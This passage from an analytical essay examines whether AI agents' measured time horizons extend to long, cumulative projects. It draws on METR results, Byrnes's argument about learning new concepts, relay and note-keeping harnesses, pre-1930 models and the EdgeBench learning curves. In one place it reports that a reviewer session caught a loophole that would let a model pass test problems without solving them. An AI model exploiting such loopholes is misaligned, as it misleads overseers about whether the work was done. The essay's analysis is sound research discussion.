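They then compared these times with the results of AI agents. The agents did worse than METR's trend would predict if the maintainers' times were used as the length of each task, but about as well as it would predict from the contractors' times, so on this code they performed like capable people who were new to the project.

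A forecast depends heavily on whose working times are used to measure a model's horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours, measured by how long contractors take. Measured by maintainers' times, its horizon is 13 to 48 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches any given length on the maintainers' scale about 9 to 17 months later than on the contractors' scale. The earlier date applies to a company that wants to replace a freelancer, and the later date to one that wants to replace the engineer who has looked after the program for five years.

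The result supports the critics less than the size of the ratio suggests. The contractors were slow, but they could still do the work in hours or days without any history on the code, so these fixes do not show a kind of knowledge that takes months to acquire. The sample was small and came from one organisation, and some of the maintainers may have been better programmers. If the ratio stayed the same for larger projects, project knowledge would cause a constant lag. The critics predict that the ratio grows, because a newcomer has to recover many more past decisions for a large redesign than for a small fix.

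A changing ratio can also distort the measured growth rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled roughly every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. One possible reason they give is that the SWE-bench time estimates were meant for engineers who already knew the code, and may have understated the time outsiders need by more on easy bugs than on hard ones.

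Suppose outsiders take ten times as long as maintainers on easy bugs and three times as long on hard ones. In a year, a model's horizon rises from one hour to eight on the outsiders' scale, which is three doublings of four months each. On the maintainers' scale it rises from 6 minutes to 160, or nearly five doublings of about two and a half months each. If outsiders were instead at a greater disadvantage on the harder work, as the critics expect, growth would look slower on the maintainers' scale than on the outsiders'.

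Kwa and colleagues also noticed in the transcripts that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves. Project knowledge often has to be found this way. The programmer who changes the billing system may have no reason to suspect that a 2019 contract matters, so she has to know that at this company it is worth asking.

### Why people still write their own emails

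In an essay published soon after METR's original results, Epoch AI noted that people were still writing emails, even though models could apparently do many tasks that take a person an hour and most emails take much less. It argued that this is partly because tasks in real jobs are bundled together and hard to separate from their surroundings.

The essay's examples are emails its author received. To answer one about a possible job, a model would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To answer a follow-up to a conversation about a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had discussed. To advise someone who wanted to do similar research, it would need to know what working at Epoch AI is like. In each case the writing is the easy part, and a person can do it quickly because he already has the context from his own experience.

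Some of this context is easy to supply, such as access to a calendar. Supplying the rest might require a company to record its staff's conversations, which raises privacy and security problems and would change how people behave at work. These obstacles could delay automation for years, but the delay would not be evidence about a model's intelligence. They also differ from the difficulty Byrnes has in mind, since most of the emails require a few missing facts rather than many connected ones. If agents do much better at office work once they can read the calendar and the meeting notes, the problem was access. The critics have a stronger case if agents still misjudge what to write after reading everything.

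The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on the ability to learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he recounts a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but thought this missed what makes the biologist valuable. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job involves many such small skills. A person picks them up from experience and a few words of correction, so an employer doesn't have to build a training programme for each one.

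He also noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he argued, most of this would be pointless. He accepted that for browsers and other widely used tools, it is more efficient to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it again, but he thought people underrate how many of the skills in a job are specific to one company.

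The inference about spending is weaker than the observation about the biologist. A company might pay to teach models Excel now because its product has to work now, even if it expects models to learn such skills on their own in two years. A test like METR's would never pick up what the macrophage example shows. The task is short and an expert can check the answer, but nobody outside the laboratory could write a complete brief for it.

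SlopCodeBench, a benchmark for coding agents, creates some project knowledge within the test. An agent writes a program and then receives new requirements in stages, which it must meet by extending its own code. In the first results, the agents' code tended to become more repetitive and harder to extend over the stages. A poor decision at the first stage may pass every test there and cause trouble only at the fourth, so tests of separate programming tasks can miss it. This is closer to cumulative work than fixing a list of bugs is. But the code and instructions still contain everything the agent needs to know, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent plans for later changes. It provides little evidence of how an agent would do if only a colleague knew some of the facts it needed.

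### Splitting the work

Those who extrapolate the trend generally answer these difficulties by arguing that nobody needs to hold a whole project in mind if someone can divide it well and pass along the necessary information. Researchers call this approach problem factorisation. Large companies already work this way. No one at an aircraft manufacturer understands the entire aircraft, but the landing gear designers have a specification containing what they need to know about the wing.

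Several years before AI agents could do useful work, the non-profit Ought tried an extreme version of Byrnes's test on people in its relay-programming trials. A programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code and some notes to the next programmer, who had ten minutes to read them and continue. The puzzles were mathematical and had short statements, so the only project knowledge was what the relay had produced. Even so, a programmer may spend most of the ten minutes working out what the last one was trying to do.

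John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has argued that such schemes assume the hard part is already done. Someone has to work out how to divide a problem into pieces that people can solve separately, and this is often most of the work of solving it. An engineer who already knows that the billing program fails because of how it rounds can give a colleague the rounding function to fix. Before she knows this, however she divides the program, she may split the fault across several parts.

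Dividing up a project is itself a task, and often a short one. A manager may spend an afternoon breaking a project into assignments for the next month, but that work draws on years in the company. Because the task isn't self-contained, a forecaster can't conclude that models can do it just because they can do other work that takes an afternoon. The comparison between METR's contractors and maintainers suggests how much longer a newcomer might take.

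In a working bureaucracy, people notice when the official division of labour makes no sense for the case in front of them and quietly do something more useful, and sensible managers let them. An agent in a strict relay can't notice a bad division because it sees only its own piece. The harness therefore needs a way for workers to report that the piece itself is wrong.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a more recent argument for splitting. He has reported that models can now often complete very large software tasks that might take a person months, as long as the results are easy to check. His harness works mostly by dividing the task into pieces. One reader suggested that the normal time horizon is misleading for such tasks, and that a better measure might be the shortest time T such that an unlimited supply of people could finish the task with each working on it for no longer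 than T. The reader thought the horizon of Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week by that measure, and Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely.

Greenblatt made the idea more precise. In his version, a model has a horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for a week and then leave, with total labour limited to about 100 times what the task would normally take. Without that limit, the team could make up for almost any amount of confusion by trying everything. The question in Byrnes's thought experiment then becomes how long each Bob would need to stay and how much labour the handovers would waste, rather than whether Bob could take over from Alice at all.

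The distinction changes what Greenblatt's results mean for the extrapolation. If a task would take one person six months, but a relay of people with three days each could also do it, the task is long but not very deep. A model that finishes it has shown that it can do three-day pieces and manage the handovers, even though it seems to have made an enormous advance on METR's scale. That may still matter a great deal. Greenblatt thought that a model with a one-week horizon in this divided sense could speed up AI research considerably, while a one-week horizon in the ordinary sense would be much less important. The reader expected such models to be weaker at learning on the job and to do best in fields close to their training, and expected people to stay closely involved for longer.

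Models may also be better suited to a relay than people are. Greenblatt thinks they are already extremely good at understanding a complicated situation if someone has written it down reasonably clearly. A programmer in Ought's trials could spend much of her ten minutes reading notes that a model would read in seconds. As long as the notes contain what matters, far more work could therefore be divided among models than among people.

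### What notes can carry

The software engineer Fong-Jones (2025) compares a coding model to a junior developer who has read every textbook but has never worked on this codebase and remembers only the last hour. She advises leaving such a colleague sticky notes about where to find the style guide and what remains to be done. But a hundred sticky notes confuse the developer, so someone has to clear out the old ones regularly. Keeping notes is therefore a separate skill, and a model has to do it with the same limited understanding of the project that made the notes necessary.

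Notes can outlast the model that wrote them. One optimist imagines a model that answers phones for a company and records what it learns until, after about 50 days, it has more notes than it can handle. By then the developer has released a better model, which takes over the notes, condenses them and perhaps gains another 50 days. If this can continue indefinitely, a company may never need a model that updates its weights on the job. The scheme works only if each new model can tell which of its predecessor's notes are still useful. It is most convincing for jobs like answering phones, where many of the lessons are separate facts about individual callers.

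A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* made a similar case to Patel. He suggested that with enough varied training, models might become general agents that work out new situations as they go, keeping notes in files. He added that one should consider all the agents a developer runs, not just one. Together, they might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill. But with tens of thousands of copies at work, and the ability to build new training environments for whatever proves difficult, they could still learn new jobs sooner than people do.

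He himself made an exception for winning a war, which no one can practise by sending 1,000 copies to fight 1,000 different wars. The exception covers much cumulative work. Thousands of copies can learn from thousands of customers or Excel sheets, but only one billing program has this history, and only one team is designing this lidar. What the copies learn elsewhere may help them when they join a project, but someone still has to learn the project itself.

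### Large projects that agents have finished

By 2026 agents had completed several projects that would take a person weeks or longer. In METR's MirrorCode, a model has to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one, which it can run but whose source code it cannot read. Models have rebuilt some programs that would probably take an engineer weeks. The work is large enough that a model has to remember or rediscover its earlier decisions to keep its code consistent. But it never has to find out what anyone wants, because the original program is a complete specification that doesn't change. Whenever the model is unsure how its program should handle some input, it can run the original and see immediately.

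AI agents had a similar advantage when they ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from another programming language to Rust. The port took 11 days under the direction of a single engineer. Bun's developers had spent years deciding what it should do, and the old code recorded the results, many of which were written down nowhere else. The agents could also read the old program's source code, which MirrorCode withholds, and the engineer could settle whatever the code left open. An engineer who joins a project normally has to learn both what the program must do and why. A port requires much less knowledge of why, because a faithful translation preserves even strange decisions without anyone having to understand them.

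These projects count against Ruthenis's unqualified 2025 claim that models break down once a program becomes complex enough. That claim no longer holds for programs that have a clear specification and can be checked quickly. The projects don't refute Byrnes's narrower claim, because in both cases a newcomer could have taken over with the help of the original program. A better test of his claim would be to ask the agents, a month after the port, to add a feature that conflicts with three of the old design decisions.

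In an experiment at the software company Salesforce, the agent relied more on knowledge it had produced itself. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent spent ten days reproducing a published result about reinforcement learning, with a person checking in once a day. The result was that training becomes unstable if a model learns from attempts made by a version of itself that is too far out of date, and that a particular correction prevents this.

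The harness's basic rule is that everything the agent needs must also be saved outside its context window. A timer starts a new session of the main model, which reads a short file on the state of the project, decides what to do, acts, and must update the file before stopping. The main model never reads raw output. Cheaper models do most of the work and report back, and no session in charge of others sees more than forty lines of any log. Each experiment has a card, written in advance, that lists the criteria for success and for stopping. At important points, a separate session with no memory of the discussion checks the plan and the evidence for mistakes.

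Over the ten days, the main model's context was reset 47 times, and according to Nijkamp and colleagues it resumed the work every time. Its early records also affected later work, although the models' weights never changed. In one case, a worker stopped watching a job that was still running, which left expensive hardware idle. The agent added a rule to every worker's instructions. When the problem happened again, the rule became part of the harness, which then prevented workers from stopping in that situation, and the problem did not recur.

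Other lessons took more work to learn. Three worker sessions had failed to find out why each training step of the larger model took 958 seconds. The main model then listed six possible causes in order of likelihood and gave a worker new directions every half hour as the measurements came in. Within one session the time per step fell to 180 seconds, and cheaper models could use the recipe afterwards. The independent reviewer noticed a loophole that would let a model pass a planned set of test problems without solving them.

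The recipe and the loophole are real project knowledge, since nobody could have looked them up and later stages depended on both. The published paper supplied the rest: which effect to look for, which correction should work, and therefore how to recognise success. The agent did not have to decide what was worth investigating, a choice that Kirgis and colleagues left partly open in their trials with unpublished research questions. It also escalated 25 questions, including nine decisions that only the person in charge could make. The researchers call the campaign an existence proof, not a benchmark. They tested their own system once and did not run the same models in a simpler harness, so their account cannot show how much the elaborate arrangement of files contributed.

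Each of the 47 resets was in effect a handover from Alice to Bob, in which a session with no memory of the project took over after reading a short file. The campaign therefore passed Byrnes's test, and he could say he always expected models to manage such projects. But it might not have passed without such disciplined notes. Whether a newcomer can take over depends on both the task and what the last worker left behind, so better harnesses can make some projects manageable that weren't before. Forecasters can reasonably expect this to continue for projects that depend on rules, recipes and records of failed attempts, which fit in a file. The campaign provides much less evidence about projects in which the agent has to form new concepts, since the original researchers had already formed and published the main ones it needed.

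## Whether a model can master new concepts without changing its weights

The Salesforce agent wrote its notes in terms it already understood, such as training steps and idle hardware. Critics of extrapolating from short tasks to cumulative work have to explain why a model could not also write down a concept that is new to it and relearn it from the notes in the next session. The most developed explanation is Byrnes's claim that real understanding has to be in the weights, which implies that the concepts a model acquired in training limit what it can do while its weights are fixed. If he is right, some cumulative work differs in kind from self-contained work, and longer context windows won't remove the difference.

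### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes imagines someone training a language model from scratch on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and nothing that descends from it. The experimenter then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and asks tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, or asks the model to take the subject further. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Nobody has run the experiment, but his reasons for the prediction form an argument:

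1. The concepts of linear algebra make sense only in terms of one another. A textbook sentence usually explains one unfamiliar concept by relating it to another.
2. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a model reads the text with the same weights and the same limited number of processing layers.
3. Making sense of an advanced concept from unfamiliar text takes more successive steps than the layers allow. Nobody can work out what an eigenvector is before working out what it means to multiply by a matrix.
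4. Anything the model writes down for itself is only more unfamiliar text.
5. The model therefore can't use the advanced concepts well enough to write anything useful about them, however long it keeps writing.

A human student can succeed with the same books because her brain changes as she reads. A sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth. Byrnes adds that sending her notes back in time to her earlier self would not help much, because her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the concepts. He thinks the model would fail just as badly if it also had Arthur Cayley's notes from when he invented the matrix in the nineteenth century.

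Byrnes makes the same point with the example of a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and told to design a cheaper lidar. The man looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers and finds that he doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a diffuse reflection is. Each entry he looks up refers to others he can't understand either. Byrnes would say that the database gives him information but not knowledge, and that people who propose longer context windows and better notes often confuse the two.

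### What happens between one word and the next

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the previous layer's lists for that token and all earlier tokens. After the top layer, the model chooses the next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

In a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. What the model works out about the 12th token at layer 7 can affect the 72nd token at layer 8 or above, but not at layer 4. A model can therefore work on many parts of a text at once, but a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last can't have more steps than the model has layers, a limit called its serial depth.

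*GPT-1905* (mhla) describes a small model with 34 layers, trained on English text from before 1905. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs ten layers to work out each new concept once it has the earlier ones. In one pass, it could then work out three new concepts that build on one another, but would run out of layers during the fourth. If it had been trained on linear algebra, it would not have this problem there, because its first few layers could recognise a word like "eigenvector" and retrieve its meaning from the weights.

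A model can partly get around this limit by writing. Each token it writes is fed back into layer 1, so a result from layer 34 can reach layer 1 as text. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can run through up to 34,000 layers in sequence. But only the chosen token returns to layer 1. The top layer had 2,176 numbers, while a choice among 32,768 tokens carries at most 15 bits of information (2^15 = 32,768). To carry a new concept from one pass to the next by this route, the model has to put it into words.

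### Replies to Byrnes

The commenter who argued longest with Byrnes agreed that current models were bad at this kind of learning and would fail the linear algebra test, but he thought continued scaling could plausibly fix this. A model might slowly work out what a matrix is and write a good explanation, and later passes could read it and continue from there. He pointed out that the main purpose of training models to reason in writing is to overcome the limit on serial steps.

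He also argued that a model already has something close to updated weights. As it reads, it stores intermediate numbers for every token at every layer, and later passes can use them. The weights and the stored numbers both affect the next token, and he saw no deep distinction between changing one and changing the other. After the model reads a clear explanation of matrices, the numbers stored for the final full stop could represent the new concept compactly.

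There are enough of these stored numbers. GPT-1905 would store roughly 148,000 per token, so a text of about 22,000 tokens would produce as many as the model has weights, 3.29 billion. But another participant noted that the numbers stored at low layers have had little processing, while the more useful ones, which reflect a lot of processing, are stored near the top, where only the upper layers of later passes can use them. The first commenter accepted this and said only that models might manage anyway.

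Byrnes replied that the textbooks presumably already contain a sentence explaining that a matrix is a linear transformation. He argued that the model's own reasoning is more text of the same kind, so adding it makes a longer textbook, which the model still has only a single pass to understand. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen any linear algebra.

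This reply seems too strong, because no single pass has to contain an understanding of the whole subject. A model that can't multiply two 20-digit numbers in one pass may be able to do it in writing, since each line of the calculation involves only a few digits. It could also check whether a vector is an eigenvector by following the definition line by line. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle do any computation this way without understanding it, but he considers that unrealistic for research.

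The work needed to follow a definition depends heavily on how many levels of other definitions it rests on. If every concept's definition uses three concepts from the level below, spelling out a concept five levels up in familiar terms takes 3^5 = 243 pieces, and ten levels up it takes 59,049. A mathematician avoids this because she can use a concept without unpacking it. If a model can write a summary of each concept and then rely on the summary, its work grows by only a few steps per level. If it has to unpack the summaries every time, deep subjects quickly become impossible. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a written summary can replace the understanding that produced it, which is an empirical question.

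The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach models to write effective summaries. A model could learn which analogies its early layers handle well, write several explanations of the same idea, and notice when one had failed and consult another. He expected the process to be messy and extremely inefficient, but said the same of human progress in linear algebra. By the end of the exchange he was a little less confident than when he started, but still thought it plausible that a good enough text could exist for some near-future model.

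Separately, he argued that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra on the job, because the field already has well-developed theories and models learn them in training. Applying existing ideas well may be enough for many improvements. A forecast about AI research could therefore hold even if Byrnes is right about new concepts, but this argument doesn't support forecasts about projects like the lidar design.

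Another participant suspected that the argument proved too much, because ten years earlier someone could have used it to show that a model would never do eight hours of an expert's work, which includes learning an unfamiliar program. Byrnes answered that getting to know a program only counts as learning for a person. He estimated that reading two billion lines of code would take a century of nonstop reading. Someone who had done it could complete METR's eight-hour tasks by recombining what she already knew, just as anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling out of a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits.

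That may be true, but it makes his position hard to test on ordinary models. Whenever a model succeeds at something new, he can attribute the success to recombination, since nobody knows exactly what the training data contained.

In the standard design, the number of layers is fixed and information flows upward through them, but developers could change both. One participant who found Byrnes's argument fairly convincing asked what would happen if the first layer could receive the top layer's output for the previous token. The weights would then only need to contain a way of learning, and the new concept could be stored in the numbers passed along. The argument's other premises are empirical, and we don't yet know how many steps a new concept takes, how far good writing can reduce that number, or how much valuable work requires concepts that nobody has written down.

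Byrnes has also argued that a model can't learn how to learn by imitation. Suppose a model is trained to predict each move of a game-playing program as the program improves over a million moves. Byrnes says that with its weights frozen, the model would not keep improving past the point where its teacher stopped, because the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them. A commenter cited a paper in which the imitator scored higher than the teacher. Byrnes suspected that the imitator had been trained on the teacher's later and better play, which the graph left out, and the commenter conceded that he had misread the graph. Byrnes suggested cutting off the training data well before the teacher peaks and checking whether the imitator keeps getting better.

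### Models that stop at 1930

Models trained only on old text come closest to the linear algebra experiment, because their developers know roughly which concepts are missing. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design on text from the modern web.

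To test whether models trained on old text could learn to program, Levine and colleagues put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context window. They then gave the models 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems. The models did far worse than models of the same size trained on the web, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, Talkie was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that it understands inverse functions.

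The steady improvement gives some support to those who expect scaling to help, but the programs look more like recombination than mastering a new subject. The test was also harder than the one Byrnes describes, because Talkie had examples but no textbook to explain what a variable or a loop is. An intelligent person from 1930 might not have got much further with the same few examples.

Talkie did much better once its weights changed. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm trained it further on 100,000 recorded runs of software-engineering agents and tested it on 446 of the real bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Over five rounds of testing, it fixed an average of 4.48%, or 20 bugs. In *talkie-web-coder*, ricdomolm reports that the web-trained twin fixed 5.75%, or about 26 bugs, after the same training. The margins of error overlap, so a model that began with no knowledge of computers ended up doing about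 as well as one that had seen plenty of code.

Byrnes would expect extensive training of the weights to help more than a handful of examples in the context window, as it did here. But the training also gave Talkie 100,000 examples, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from changing the weights and how much from having more examples. Both scores are also very low, and they come from a developer's model cards, which weren't peer reviewed.

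Physics would be a harder test, since a model would have to give up some of the concepts it learned in training. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The models trained only on old text so far are tiny compared with current ones. GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens, with nothing about special relativity or the photon. Its context window holds 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of a textbook, which is too small for Byrnes's experiment.

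Its developer also trained a related model, GPT-1900, by reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics can't account for observations such as the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so this is further evidence about learning through the weights. The model's task was also far easier than that of physicists in 1900, who had to find out which of many puzzling observations mattered. The developer already knew and could choose the important ones.

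Modern text that leaks into the training data makes such results harder to interpret. Old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The standard version of GPT-1900 includes some text from after 1900, according to the card for a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. These leaks probably matter little for Python, because modern introductions to old novels don't teach programming, but a single modern footnote could give away the answer to a physics problem.

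Researchers can look for leaks of later text into a model's training data by measuring the probability the model assigns to events after its cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 dated historical events and finds that the assigned probabilities start to fall around the models' cutoff dates. But this method can miss a leak, because a correct answer about an event before the cutoff could come from a modern account of it.

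A small model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its fixed weights. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. Machine transcriptions of old books are also full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

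Talkie may also be poor at noticing gaps in its knowledge. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) describes asking its chat version for an SVG, a type of image file, of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that one "was generated in 1860" and described how the bird sat on the saddle. The commenter's proposal for learning through written explanations requires a model that can tell when it hasn't understood a word. Larger models are better at this, so Talkie's failure is weak evidence about them. But if a model as weak as Talkie could extend an unfamiliar subject from a textbook, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's argument.

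### New knowledge for the best models

The best models have read so much that researchers need very obscure or invented material to test whether they can learn something new. An early test used a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, with the book and other materials in its context window, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example translations rather than its grammatical explanations. This fits Byrnes's view that models make good use of examples in their context but poor use of unfamiliar theory, although a new language still describes a largely familiar world.

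*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of knowledge. Experts wrote 500 documents containing material that models were unlikely to know, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on these documents, and about half depend on the solutions to earlier tasks. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and can reach 65,000. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models tested solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

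These percentages make the answers look worse than they were. Dou and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the answer met every criterion on a list, which had 16.6 criteria on average. If all the criteria were independent and equally hard, GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% would mean it met about 92% of them (0.917^16.6 ≈ 0.237). The scores also date from February 2026, and the best models have improved a great deal since then.

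Results varied with the kind of knowledge. All the models solved more than 29% of the tasks on invented laws and regulations, where they could often find the relevant provision and apply it. Most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on invented mathematical systems, even though models of that generation were strong at familiar mathematics. On tasks that required finding laws in data or working within a simulated environment, the models averaged 11.8%. More reasoning helped only slightly, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Byrnes would predict most of this, because the concepts in a mathematical system depend on one another far more than the clauses of a regulation do.

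The errors suggest that many answers failed because the models overlooked information or didn't follow instructions, rather than because the concepts were too difficult. In more than half of its failed answers, GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document, and in about a third it broke instructions on format. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a technical manual. It correctly refused to use a safety override that didn't exist, but it left out the mandatory request for airspace and the details of the drone and its destination.

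*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) supports this reading. It traces 95.5% of the specification items for CL-bench tasks back to the text that models receive. Explicit statements account for 71.6%. Twelve existing methods for helping models use such material brought only limited gains. If most of what an answer needs is stated outright, a low score mainly shows that models overlook or misapply instructions, and is only weak evidence about whether they can form new concepts.

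A better test would score the two abilities separately. *CLBench-V* (2026), which uses charts, maps and scanned pages as well as text, has three levels: finding the relevant evidence, applying new information, and learning new knowledge well enough to transfer it. The third is the hardest. If models keep improving on the first two but not on the third, Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge will look much stronger.

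### Methods that change the weights

If new concepts have to be in the weights, developers can try to put them there. Ordinary further training does this, as it did for Talkie, but Dou and colleagues point out that it is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it gains new ones. A cheaper method, LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. In GPT-1905, for example, a square block of weights has 2,176 × 2,176 entries, or about 4.7 million. A LoRA adapter can represent a change to the whole block with two much narrower blocks, each 2,176 × 8, which have only about 35,000 entries in total.

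Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, makes this almost instant. A second network takes in a document and produces an adapter for the main model, in effect approximating the result of thousands of training steps. The main model can then answer questions about the document without having it in its context window. One participant in the discussion saw this as a reason to doubt that models are inherently worse than people at continual learning.

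Byrnes did not think this counted as mastering new concepts, because answering questions about a document is different from extending the subject it describes. The method may also only move his problem to the network that reads the document, which also has fixed weights and limited depth. If that network was not trained on any linear algebra, it too has to make sense of the textbook before it can produce a useful adapter. Another participant noted that current adapters are probably too small to hold a new field of knowledge, but that a much larger one could have as many weights as the model itself.

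A slower approach would let models learn in context for a few months and then train what they learned into the next version. One commenter estimated that a context window of ten million tokens could hold about a year of speech from someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. If developers trained a new version every three or four months, a model's notes would need to last only until the next training run. Developers would still have to turn months of work into useful training examples, and choosing them well may take as much understanding of the project as writing a good handover.

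Byrnes doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, however often they repeated the cycle. When a commenter pointed to a recent system that had made progress in mathematics in a similar way, he replied that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid arguments, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. He added that time would tell. Another participant had long argued, like Byrnes, that learning in the context window would not be enough, but said that the naive implications of this view had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards betting that occasional further training on a model's own reasoning would suffice.

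### What this means for the trend

METR's trend already includes weight changes, because each new model has different weights from the last. Developers make those changes before the test, using text and exercises from around the world. Extending the trend therefore assumes that next year's model will already have learned the concepts its tasks require. That assumption is weakest for projects in which the model must develop new concepts as it works.

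If using a new concept fluently does require changing a model's weights, the horizon on such projects could stall while METR's figures kept rising. Models would get better and faster at the early stages, then fail around the point where the work starts to depend on concepts formed along the way. A method that successfully updated the weights could then produce a sudden jump. Suppose a model can do the first 40 hours of a project before its lack of new concepts stops it, and nightly training on its own work lets it continue to 400 hours. That tenfold increase would arrive with a single release, whereas a trend that doubles every four months would take about 13 months to produce it.

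## What agents are measured to learn during a task

Researchers can directly measure how much a model with fixed weights improves as it works by scoring its work repeatedly during a long run. METR's horizons are based only on whether a model finished, so they don't measure this improvement.

The largest study of this kind is *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. It gave each of five models three 12-hour runs on each of 134 tasks. The tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. In one, the agent has to reconstruct the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the detectors' data. Experts needed an average of 57.2 hours, and at most 320, on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time, so these tasks are far longer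 than most in METR's original suite. The agent can run its own tests and submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis.

### A curve that flattens

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score closely follows this formula:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^b)

Here t is the time worked and S(t) is the best score so far. Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches, tmid is the time when the model reaches half that ceiling, and b sets how sharply the score climbs around that time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted ceiling is 55 points out of 100, tmid is 0.8 hours and b is 0.93. After two hours the formula gives 55 / (1 + 0.4^0.93), or 38.6 points, and the measured average was 39.0. Doubling the working time from 48 to 96 minutes adds 8.6 points, while doubling it from 12 to 24 hours would add less than 2.

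| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models made most of their gains early. But GPT-5.5 scored as much after two hours as GPT-5.4 did after six, and OpenAI released the two models only seven weeks apart. A limit measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next, as with METR's horizons.

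Zhu and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was below one point for every model, but there was little change left to predict. Opus 4.8 gained only about three points in the second half of its run, so a prediction of no further change would have been off by one or two points on average. The formula also fit longer runs, including 72-hour runs of two models on 18 tasks.

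Progress on single tasks is much less regular. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the group's shorter account of the study, shows one agent improving steadily, another improving quickly and then stalling, and a third stuck for hours before a late breakthrough. The formula fits better as more tasks are averaged, but it would be little help in predicting when progress on a single project will stall or resume.

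The curve's shape also can't show that the agents are learning. Zhu and colleagues tried three other S-shaped curves, and all fitted almost as well, with typical errors between 0.39 and 0.41 points. One of these includes, as a special case, the curve that pure repetition would produce. An agent that kept trying without learning anything would also improve its best score, quickly at first and then more slowly.

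### What the improvement consists of

In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 improved the score by at least a tenth of a point. It first built a complete analysis that the judge could score. When general repairs stopped helping, it split the remaining error into parts and found that the main weakness was its description of how the two merging objects moved. Recalibrating that description raised its score from 64 to 89. The agent then left it unchanged and worked on the signal from one of the two detectors, raising the score for that part from about 47 to 95.

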